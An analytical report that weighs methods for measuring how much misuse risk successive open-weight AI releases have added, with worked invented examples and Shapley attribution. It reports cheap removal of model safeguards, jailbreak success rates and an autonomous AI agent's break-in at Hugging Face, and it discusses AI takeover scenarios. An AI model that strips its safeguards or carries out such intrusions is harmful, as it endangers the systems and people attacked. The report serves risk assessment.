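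Small differences in testing effort can affect scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran several mathematics tests using an answer format that Z.AI recommends. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. An assessor who used the recommended format for one model and a generic one for its predecessor could mistake the resulting difference in scores for progress.

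Finally, the assessor plots the best score so far against time. The line rises only when a release beats everything before it. A model that comes second doesn't move the line even if it makes attacks much cheaper, so the assessor should plot cost separately. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run of AISI's simulated attack on a company network costs about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other two, but at that price an attacker could run it many times.

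### Testing old models again

A test on release day is not enough, because a published model can become more dangerous without any new release. People find better ways to fine-tune it and write better scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools, keep notes and try again.

The score of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its release in June 2026 was clearly not the most that its base model could support. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored zero on one of Anthropic's tests of breaking into software, while GLM-5.3, which has the same base model, scored 4%. Xu attributes the improvement to extensive further training. Few misusers have Z.AI's skill or computing power, so this does not mean that a criminal gang could have made the same improvement.

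In the invented example, suppose R4 scores 50 on a hacking test on the day of its release, and R5 later scores 60. Between the two releases, somebody writes a scaffold that raises R4's score to 56. The open frontier has then risen by 6 points without a new release, and R5 adds only 4. An assessor who never retested R4 would credit R5 with all 10. If a later scaffold raises R5's score to 70, a record that stops at 60 understates the total increase.

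So the record needs two scores for each model, one with the tools available on release day and one with today's. The release-day score shows what the developer could have known, while the current one shows what the model can do now. The reference model from 2023 needs retesting too, or the comparison will credit newer weights with gains that came from newer tools. (If the question is simply how much more people can do now than in 2023, for whatever reason, the assessor should leave the old reference score alone.)

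Because open-weight releases are permanent, an assessor with a new test can run it on every open-weight model ever published. Providers retire closed models, which can leave gaps in a series that outsiders cannot fill.

### Worst-case fine-tuning as a measuring method

A model that refuses to attack a system scores zero on the task, even if it would have succeeded, so testing the model as released measures its willingness as well as its ability. Changing that willingness can be cheap, and Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

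Worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI used on gpt-oss, tries to measure a model's ability alone. Assessors train the model to stop refusing requests, reward it for solving tasks like those someone misusing it would face, and then record its best test result.

The result is still only a lower bound on what somebody could eventually get out of the model, because assessors stop when their time or money runs out, while misusers can keep trying for years and use methods invented after its release. But it may overstate what a particular misuser could achieve, since a large developer's training team is much better at drawing out a model's capabilities than a lone criminal.

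The assessor therefore has to specify the attacker for "worst case" to mean much. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends describing the adversary's technical skill, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before the evaluation starts. For a series of releases over several years, the assessor would also have to keep this description fixed. Otherwise, part of the measured rise in risk could come from assuming a richer attacker each year.

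Fine-tuning can also raise a model's test score more than its usefulness to a real attacker if the training tasks closely resemble the test tasks. Assessors can reduce this effect by making the two sets of tasks quite different, but they then risk missing capabilities that more targeted training would have brought out.

The main public evaluations of 2026 did not go this far. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' abilities and expected its results to slightly underestimate them. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's latest model through an API, so it could not alter the weights.

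The underestimate probably varies between models, so it won't cancel out when the assessor subtracts one score from another. In biology, where models often refuse, a new model with stricter refusals could look less capable than its predecessor even if it is more capable. Refusals matter less in hacking, at least for GLM-5.2, which never refused in ten of CAISI's tasks that involved building an exploit (a working method of attack through a software flaw).

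### What the evaluations of 2025 and 2026 found

The evidence is best for hacking. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the most capable closed models released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded novices to tasks for experts. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimated would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders.

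Those results predate GLM-5.3. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that a downloadable model had similar abilities. Vonk gives results from two tests. In the first, on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a gap small enough that chance could easily produce it. In the second, of 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%.

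One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and concluded that the model significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors. They added that defenders could use the same capabilities. The conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.AI. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 more cyber-capable than any earlier open-weight model. The security firm Irregular also found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according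 to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Two tests show a rise in capability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, but nobody can combine their results into one number. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On Anthropic's second test, the score rose from zero to 4%, which is an infinite increase in relative terms but a small one in percentage points.

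The evidence on biology and chemistry is thinner. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers both, along with hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment but had no power to change the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's April version and three rivals: GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight models and the best closed ones.

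This release would not raise any line on a plot of the open frontier, although the model could help users find and exploit software flaws and did better than human baselines on some biology tests. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the model also cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The comparison places the model among its rivals in late 2026 but does not measure the total change across all of them since 2023.

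### Why the lag does not give the total

Much of the published evidence comes as a lag, meaning how many months earlier a closed model had reached the same level.

| Assessor | Open-weight models | What the tests covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General capability | About 8 months |
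| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |

Zhang cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the lag in general capability is six months to a year. AISI and CAISI used different tasks to test GLM-5.2's hacking, so their agreement is reassuring. The lag in hacking also seems to have shortened since 2025.

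Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate how long they have before others can download what the best closed models can do now. The lag is a poor measure of cumulative risk because closed models keep improving. If it had stayed at six months since 2023, the best open-weight models would still have become far more capable. The lag could even grow while open-weight models became more dangerous, if closed models improved faster.

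Still, an assessor with a good record of closed models could shift their line later by the lag to get a rough line for open-weight models. This might work for hacking, since AISI has tracked frontier models' abilities there since 2023. Any uncertainty in the lag would carry over to the estimate, and a lag measured in hacking can't be used to estimate the lag in biology.

Nobody has published a series that tests every leading open-weight release since 2023 on the same dangerous tasks, with the same effort and after worst-case fine-tuning. The closest efforts are partial. AISI's public comparison includes only two named open-weight models. CAISI puts American and Chinese models on one scale over time, but its overall scale measures general capability. Concordia AI set up a monitoring platform partly to track changes over time, which one-off evaluations do not do. The platform covers models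 from 15 developers in four risk domains, but it started late, with a first report on the third quarter of 2025, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

### When a test runs out

Even a well-kept series can no longer distinguish between models once they all score near the test's maximum. CAISI gave five models three sets of competition mathematics problems, and every model scored at least 95% on each. On one set, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. But on CAISI's version of the Chrome test, which is harder and gives partial credit, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

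CAISI's scale makes the reason clear. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task together. In the simplest version, a model of ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400)).

Chess ratings use the same formula. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. So a model that solves a task half the time would solve it 91% of the time with 400 more points, 99% with 800 and 99.9% with 1,200. The last 400 points are as large an improvement as the first, but a test of 58 problems is too small to detect it.

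At that point the assessor needs a harder test and a way to connect it with the old one. Statistics offices have the same problem with price indexes. When people stop buying DVD players, the office replaces them in the basket of goods, prices the old and new baskets in the same month, and scales the new series to continue from the old. Assessors can do something similar by giving both tests to the same models. CAISI still uses results from older hacking tests, such as Cybench and CVE-Bench, when it places models on its scale.

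An error in any link carries into every later figure. Suppose each link is typically off by 30 points. After four links, the typical error is 60 points if the errors are independent (30 × √4), but 120 points if they are all in the same direction (30 × 4).

Errors in linking an old test to a new one may well all go in the same direction, because newer models have often seen the old test's questions during training, which makes their scores on it too high. The assessor therefore overestimates these models and, when they struggle with the new test, concludes that its tasks are harder than they are. Later models that solve those tasks get too much credit. Contamination is a real possibility with public tests. Z.AI cited standard benchmarks to place GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a test that CAISI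 had written and kept private.

Assessors often don't need a link for open-weight models, because they can run the new test on all the old models. This works only if the new test includes some easy tasks. GLM-5.2 scored zero on Anthropic's second test, and a test on which every model before 2026 scores zero cannot measure the rise up to then. AISI's mixture of novice and expert tasks is better suited to a long series.

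### From test scores to risk

Estimating risk from scores requires a model of how attacks happen, so a line showing that scores have doubled does not show that risk has doubled.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most developed public attempt for hacking. Each of its nine risk models breaks a different kind of attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a success does. Multiplying the four gives the expected harm. Human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, made the estimates by judging what a given score on two hacking benchmarks would imply for each factor. Barrett and colleagues then ran many simulations with values drawn from the estimated ranges, so that the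 result would reflect the uncertainty in the estimates.

This is useful because it shows which guess matters most and lets others replace it, but the experts had little real-world data to check their guesses against. The model also depends on two particular benchmarks. CAISI had listed one of them, Cybench, among its historical tests by July 2026. Once models score near the top of a benchmark, experts have to make a new judgment about what a score on its replacement would mean.

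Equal gains in a model's test score can mean unequal gains in risk. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and the model's test score is its chance of success at each step. Raising the score from 50% to 60% raises the whole attack's chance of success from about 3% to about 8%, a gain of 5 percentage points. Raising the score from 80% to 90% raises that chance from about 33% to about 59%, a gain of 26 points, which is more than five times as large.

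A large improvement in a model's scores can also add little risk. If an attacker can make a hundred independent attempts at no risk, a 5% chance of success per attempt gives a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so doubling the 5% to 10% adds almost nothing. And if an attack needs a material that the model cannot help anyone obtain, better scores may hardly change the risk until someone finds a way to get it.

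In the main invented example, suppose the best score is 10 before any release, and 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 after R1 to R5. Each release adds 10 points, but the stepwise increases in risk grow from 0.2 to 0.6. An assessor who learned from R1 that 10 points meant a 0.2 increase in risk, and applied this to all five releases, would estimate the cumulative increase at 1.0, when it is actually 2.0.

For harms that are already common, assessors can skip part of this and count the harm itself. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A yearly count of such images would be better evidence of cumulative harm than any test score, although it would often be impossible to trace an image to a particular model. Assessors can't use this approach for pandemics, since waiting for the data would defeat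 the purpose of assessing the risk.

It therefore seems best to give the risk estimate as a range and to publish it separately from the capability series, so that people who reject the risk model can still use the capability series.

### Shifting baselines in environmental assessment

Environmental scientists have dealt with moving baselines for much longer. In his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and does the same, so nobody notices the full loss. Pauly wanted scientists to use old anecdotes, such as one about a fisherman in the 1920s who was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets between Denmark and Sweden. Assessors of open-weight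 models can check an early baseline more easily, since they can still download Llama 2 and test it.

US environmental law once had a rule for cumulative effects. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as approving a dam or a highway. Regulations issued in 1978 required agencies to consider the effect of each action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever was responsible for them. Under those regulations, cumulative impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions", a description that fits R1 to R5 fairly well.

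The rule required agencies to consider the total but did not forbid them to add to it. Guidance from 2005 also let agencies treat the present state of the environment as a summary of past actions, without examining each one. This saved a lot of work, but an agency that recorded only the present state had no record of how far the environment had already declined. Similarly, an AI assessor who used today's open frontier as a summary of all earlier releases would have no record of how much risk those releases had already added.

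The rule is no longer in force. The first Trump administration removed the definition of cumulative impact in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the White House council responsible for the regulations moved to rescind all of them. The rescission took effect that April and became final in January 2026. The Act remains, and agencies now follow their own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a railway in Utah, that an agency reviewing one project need not study the effects of separate projects that the first might encourage. The EU still requires the environmental report on a large project to cover how the project's effects add to those of other existing or approved projects.

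## Comparing with a world without open releases

Subtracting the 2023 level of risk from today's level would overstate the effect of open releases, even if both were measured perfectly, because some of the rise would have happened anyway. Closed models would have improved, and some people would have got past their filters. Thieves might have stolen model weights, or careless employees might have leaked them. Hacking tools and DNA synthesis would have got better and cheaper.

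A fairer comparison is with an imagined world in which nobody published any model weights but closed models and other technology kept developing. Open releases account for the difference between today's actual risk and today's risk in that world.

The invented example has so far assumed that closed models and defences never changed. If closed models and other technology would by themselves have raised the risk from 1.0 to between 1.3 and 2.2, and the level after R5 is still 3.0, then open releases account for between 0.8 and 1.7 of that level. The 2.0 measured from the fixed baseline is therefore too high.

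### Building the history

The analyst first chooses the date when the imagined history departs from the real one. The date matters because open releases help later developers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese labs initially built their models on Meta's open-weight Llama and its architecture. A history that departs before Llama's release removes that starting point, while one that departs in 2025 leaves those labs with what they learned from Llama and everyone with its weights. In the invented example, a history that departs after R3 includes the risk of 1.9 reached by then, so R4 and R5 together can account for at most 1.1, unless the risk would have fallen without them.

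The builder also has to decide what counts as a release. Meta restricted who could use LLaMA 1 in March 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the case to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce. LLaMA 1 could still have leaked in a world without open releases.

The comparison also depends on who stops publishing. It could be every developer or only those in one country, which is closer to what a government could bring about. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. In the invented example, suppose R1 to R4 come from a country that stops publishing and R5 comes from elsewhere. If risk depends only on the open frontier, it still reaches 3.0, though perhaps later if R5's developer had learned from the earlier models.

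Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability", and argues that China has not yet decided how to balance them. That October, after China proposed new export controls on AI, an opinion piece in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argued that Beijing was not stopping the outflow of models but was making clear that it could.

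The builder then has to estimate how well closed providers would have blocked misuse. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are inherently safer, since people can get around the safeguards on an API too. The estimate should also be based on the least careful company with a capable model rather than the average provider, because a misuser can choose which company to use. If DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot AI had kept their weights private, they would presumably have sold access instead, and their filters would have mattered more than Anthropic's.

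Those companies might not have fallen far behind either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in July 2026 that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. A developer can distil a closed model through its programming interface, so distillation would have continued in a world without published weights.

### Which assumption moves the answer most

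To see how much each assumption matters, suppose that closed models in the invented example would have added 2.0 to the risk if their providers had blocked no misuse at all. Let s be the share of this risk that gets past the providers' safeguards. Let t be the risk from theft, leaks and other technology, and d the extra risk because defenders and safety researchers have no open models to work with. Then:

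Risk without open releases = 1.0 + 2.0 × s + t + d

The builder thinks s is between 10% and 40%, t between 0.1 and 0.2, and d between 0 and 0.2. The middle values give 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 1.75, so open releases account for 1.25. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Assumption changed (invented example) | Range | Risk without open releases | Risk due to open releases |
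|---|---|---|---|
| Share getting past closed safeguards (s) | 10% to 40% | 1.45 to 2.05 | 1.55 to 0.95 |
| Lost help to defence and research (d) | 0 to 0.2 | 1.65 to 1.85 | 1.35 to 1.15 |
| Theft, leaks and other technology (t) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.70 to 1.80 | 1.30 to 1.20 |
| All three together | as above | 1.3 to 2.2 | 1.7 to 0.8 |

Varying the assumption about safeguards changes the answer by 0.6, three times as much as varying the next most influential assumption. The ranges are invented, so this proves nothing about the real world, but there is a reason to expect a similar result there. The share s multiplies everything that closed models can do, and the best closed models can usually do more than the best open ones. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot AI's model significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent closed frontier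 models. Most of the dangerous capability would therefore have existed without open releases, but in closed models with filters.

Experts on biological risk also seem to think safeguards matter a great deal. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

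According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts also predicted that two measures together would bring the risk back close to its baseline. The first would be to require frontier models to be closed and protected against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The second would be for major economies to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders.

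This may be the closest thing to an expert estimate of a world without open releases, but it combines the absence of open releases with required screening of DNA orders. Governments could require screening while developers kept publishing weights. An assessor who included screening in the imagined world but not in the real one would blame open releases for the effects of lax rules on DNA orders.

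### Effects that run both ways

The second key update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safety practices from open models. Closed models might therefore be weaker today without open releases. If slower progress cut the 2.0 in the formula to 1.6, the middle estimate of the risk without open releases would fall from 1.75 to 1.65, and the part due to open releases would rise to 1.35.

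Without open releases, the safeguards on closed models might be harder or easier to defeat. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so closed models might be harder to attack if attackers had no open models to practise on. But safety researchers also use open models, and some safeguards on closed models might not exist without that research.

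A real incident shows how open-weight models can help defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts many such models, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events with closed models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also meant that the analysis did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

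The incident shows that open weights can help defenders when closed models fail them. It does not show how much worse off defenders would be without open releases, because closed providers might have set up special access for verified security teams. Anyone building the comparison has to decide how likely that is. Private analysis on the company's own machines would be harder to replace.

There is wider disagreement about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also signed by Nvidia, Meta and more than 200 other companies and organisations, argues that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. It adds that closed models can be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders.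 In biology, capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

Both could be right, in different domains. A software company that finds a hole can often send out a fix within days, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Tse and colleagues say the outcome depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than open-weight capabilities. The sign of d may therefore differ between hacking and biology, and a builder who uses one value for both will probably be wrong about at least one.

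The case for needing open weights is stronger in safety research, because some work on how models reason internally requires access to the parameters, which an ordinary API does not provide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research among the benefits of open-weight models. As with defence, the size of this benefit depends on how much access closed developers would otherwise have given to outsiders.

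### Greenblatt's case for accepting some harm

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt quantified a comparison of this kind in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (9 June 2025). Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt asked what would happen if developers published the weights of models that clearly had this capability.

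Greenblatt estimated about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of this comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thought such models would raise the chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33 points or pandemics worse than COVID-19, and his emphasis on extreme outcomes allows for the latter.

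In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo estimated that epidemics and pandemics since 1900 have killed an average of about 2.4 million people a year, adjusted for today's population. Greenblatt's estimate would add about 4% to that.

Greenblatt's comparison world has no open-weight models at this level, and its closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with bioweapons. This assumes better safeguards than some closed models actually had. Greenblatt noted that in mid-2025 o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were available without such safeguards, although they outperformed expert virologists on a troubleshooting test. He thought it quite plausible that o3 had already reached the dangerous level. If closed models in the comparison world had been that poorly protected, many of the 100,000 deaths would have happened even without open releases.

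Greenblatt valued the expected deaths at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. For economic benefits alone to offset this, publishing the weights would have to raise world output by around 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model in closed form, and he was sceptical that it would. Özcan and colleagues found few specific studies of the economic benefits of open-weight models. They cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run, but this covers all open-source software, so it is weak evidence of the difference between releasing an AI model openly and keeping it closed.

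Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that the benefits of releasing models at this level probably outweighed the harm, because open weights could reduce the larger, later danger of AI systems taking over from humans. Releases could help safety researchers outside the big companies and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, mostly in a takeover.

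Greenblatt did not calculate how large the reduction would have to be, but it can be worked out from his figures. The expected later toll is 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. To offset 100,000 deaths, each year of publishing would have to reduce that toll by about one part in 16,000. No study could detect such a small effect. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether open weights make a takeover more or less likely, and Greenblatt acknowledged that they could do either. They might help outside researchers build more powerful AI, or they might slow progress by taking revenue from the largest companies.

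He did not want to campaign for such releases, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he advised people mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against them either, partly because open-weight models were popular and opposing them would hurt those people politically. He also thought developers who released such models should at least filter virology out of the training data and push for better DNA screening.

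He limited his conclusion to a range of capability. He expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive on their own. Models that greatly accelerated bioweapons research would probably be too dangerous as well. The case for open weights would also weaken if closed companies gave safety researchers better access.

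### What has changed since June 2025

Open-weight models almost immediately came close to the best closed models on at least one relevant test. Zhang reports that in August 2025 gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss. Each of these models therefore added little in biology when measured against a rolling baseline. Greenblatt's comparison removes all of them together, so the harm does not look smaller just because the models are similar.

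There is also better evidence on what novices can do with AI, from a randomised trial that the company Active Site ran in a real laboratory with models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reported that access to the models did not significantly affect whether the 153 novices completed a core set of tasks. This suggests that those models had not reached the level Greenblatt was writing about, despite their high scores on written tests. The result does not refute his estimate of what would happen once models reached that level, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

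In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial, unlike the completed one, found a fivefold improvement from AI. After seeing the completed trial's results and each other's forecasts, they agreed more closely about biological risk.

The capabilities that would reverse Greenblatt's conclusion are no longer remote. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's December 2026 policy includes self-replication and self-improvement among the loss-of-control risks to assess before a release. Anyone who cites Greenblatt in favour of publishing a 2026 model should first show that it is still within the range of capabilities he had in mind.

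### The practice and the single model

The no-open-release comparison is useful for deciding whether open release should continue as a practice. A developer deciding whether to publish a particular model, such as R5, needs the rolling baseline instead, because R1 to R4 are already out.

Even when the question is about the practice of open release, comparison with a history that diverges in 2023 gives only indirect evidence, because a government that ended open releases today would still have to deal with all the existing weights. The government therefore needs a second comparison, between futures with and without new open releases from today. Past evidence helps with this, for instance on how quickly open models reached the level of closed ones and how often filters failed.

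Someone who expects open releases to become harmful later might want to stop them early to set a precedent. Greenblatt considered this argument and was not persuaded, because it means fighting hard against releases that may do more good than harm, for an uncertain effect on later ones. The argument is stronger if companies will find it hard to stop releasing open models once their customers depend on them.

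### A history nobody can observe

An obvious objection to this comparison is that nobody can check it. A world without open releases never existed, so anyone describing it has to guess how hundreds of companies and governments would have behaved. Even in the real world, Casper and colleagues note, it is hard to track where open-weight models spread and what people do with them. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it did not yet know whether the attacker had used a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model with no safeguards. Until investigators can determine which, nobody can say with confidence whether the attack would have happened without open releases.

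This is a good reason to distrust any single figure. But the fixed baseline also relies on an imagined history, in which everything except open releases stood still after 2023, and that history is certainly wrong. Someone modeling a world without open releases can at least state each assumption and test some of them. For example, researchers can measure how often people get past the filters on today's closed models, which would narrow the range for s.

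Ranges can also be enough to choose between policies. Suppose a government in the invented example is deciding whether to end open releases or allow them but require DNA screening, and it compares the risk ten years from now. If closed safeguards are strong, the risk will be 3.4 without open releases and 3.2 with screening. If they are weak, the risk will be 4.4 without open releases and 4.0 with screening. The ranges overlap, but the risk is lower with screening in both cases, so the government can choose screening without knowing how strong the safeguards are. It should compare the policies under the same assumptions each time, rather than compare the best case for one with the worst case for the other.

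If ending open releases did better with strong safeguards and screening did better with weak ones, the government still would not know which to choose, but it would know to investigate how strong the safeguards are. The method fails when the person building the range of possibilities does not think of an important one.

### Choosing a convenient history

When each release is compared with a world without open releases, developers of open-weight models can't use earlier releases to excuse their own, because none of the five models exists in that world. Under a rolling baseline, R5's developer can argue that R4 was already available, and R4's developer can say the same about R3.

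Developers of open-weight models can still use closed models to make their own releases look less risky. They will prefer a hypothetical history in which closed models' safeguards fail and thieves steal the weights, which puts the risk due to open releases at 0.8 in the invented example. A company that sells closed models will prefer a history in which its own filters work and nobody seeks a substitute for the missing open models, which puts the risk at 1.7. Both figures fall within the range, though the second is more than twice the first.

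Commercial interest does not predict everyone's position, though. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed the open letter even though they offer mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

Companies can also excuse their own releases by pointing to those they expect from others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take account of the risk expected from competitors' systems, each may behave recklessly because it assumes that the others will. A forward-looking history in which someone else always publishes would give every developer this excuse. The history therefore has to remove all open releases at once, unless the policy under discussion would stop only some of them.

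A single developer should not choose the hypothetical history that others use to judge its releases. All developers could report their results under the same few histories, including one in which closed models have strong safeguards and one in which they have weak ones. Each developer could still argue for the history it finds most plausible, but readers could see how much its conclusion depended on that choice.

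## Dividing the total among releases with the Shapley value

Once assessors have settled on a total, they can ask how much of it each release accounts for. In the invented example, with closed models and defences again held fixed, the total is 2.0. If risk depends only on the open frontier, two obvious ways of dividing the total fail because the parts don't add up to 2.0. The first is to count the risk each release would have added if it had come out alone. That gives 0.2 for R1, 0.5 for R2, 0.9 for R3, 1.4 for R4 and 2.0 for R5, which add up to 5.0. The second is to count how far the risk would fall if one release vanished and the other four stayed. That gives 0.6 for R5 and zero for each of the others, for a sum of 0.6.

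The stepwise increases do add up to 2.0, but they depend on which release came first. The releases' Shapley values also add up to 2.0, and they remove this dependence by averaging each release's increase over all possible release orders.

### The formula and the axioms behind it

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 for games in which players can form coalitions. His 1967 paper *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

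With only R4 and R5, there are two possible orders. If R4 comes first, it adds 1.4 and R5 adds 0.6. If R5 comes first, it adds 2.0 and R4 adds nothing. The averages are 0.7 for R4 and 1.3 for R5, which sum to 2.0.

For n releases, let v(S) be the risk that a set S of releases would have added to the baseline if nobody had published the others. The share of release i is

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

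where the sum runs over every set S that contains i, and |S| is the number of releases in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the rest of S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the rest of S comes before i. With five releases and an S of three, for example, it is 2! × 2! / 5!, or 4 orders out of 120.

The case for using this average rather than another is that only this formula satisfies three axioms from 1953. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists them. First, the shares must add up to the total, and a player who never makes a difference must get nothing. Second, swapping the players' names must not change the shares, so two releases that add the same amount to every set get the same share (symmetry). Third, if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share must be the sum of that player's shares in the two (linearity).

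Because the Shapley value is linear, an assessor can calculate shares separately for hacking and for biology, where different models may lead, and then add them, provided that the total harm is the sum of the harms in each area.

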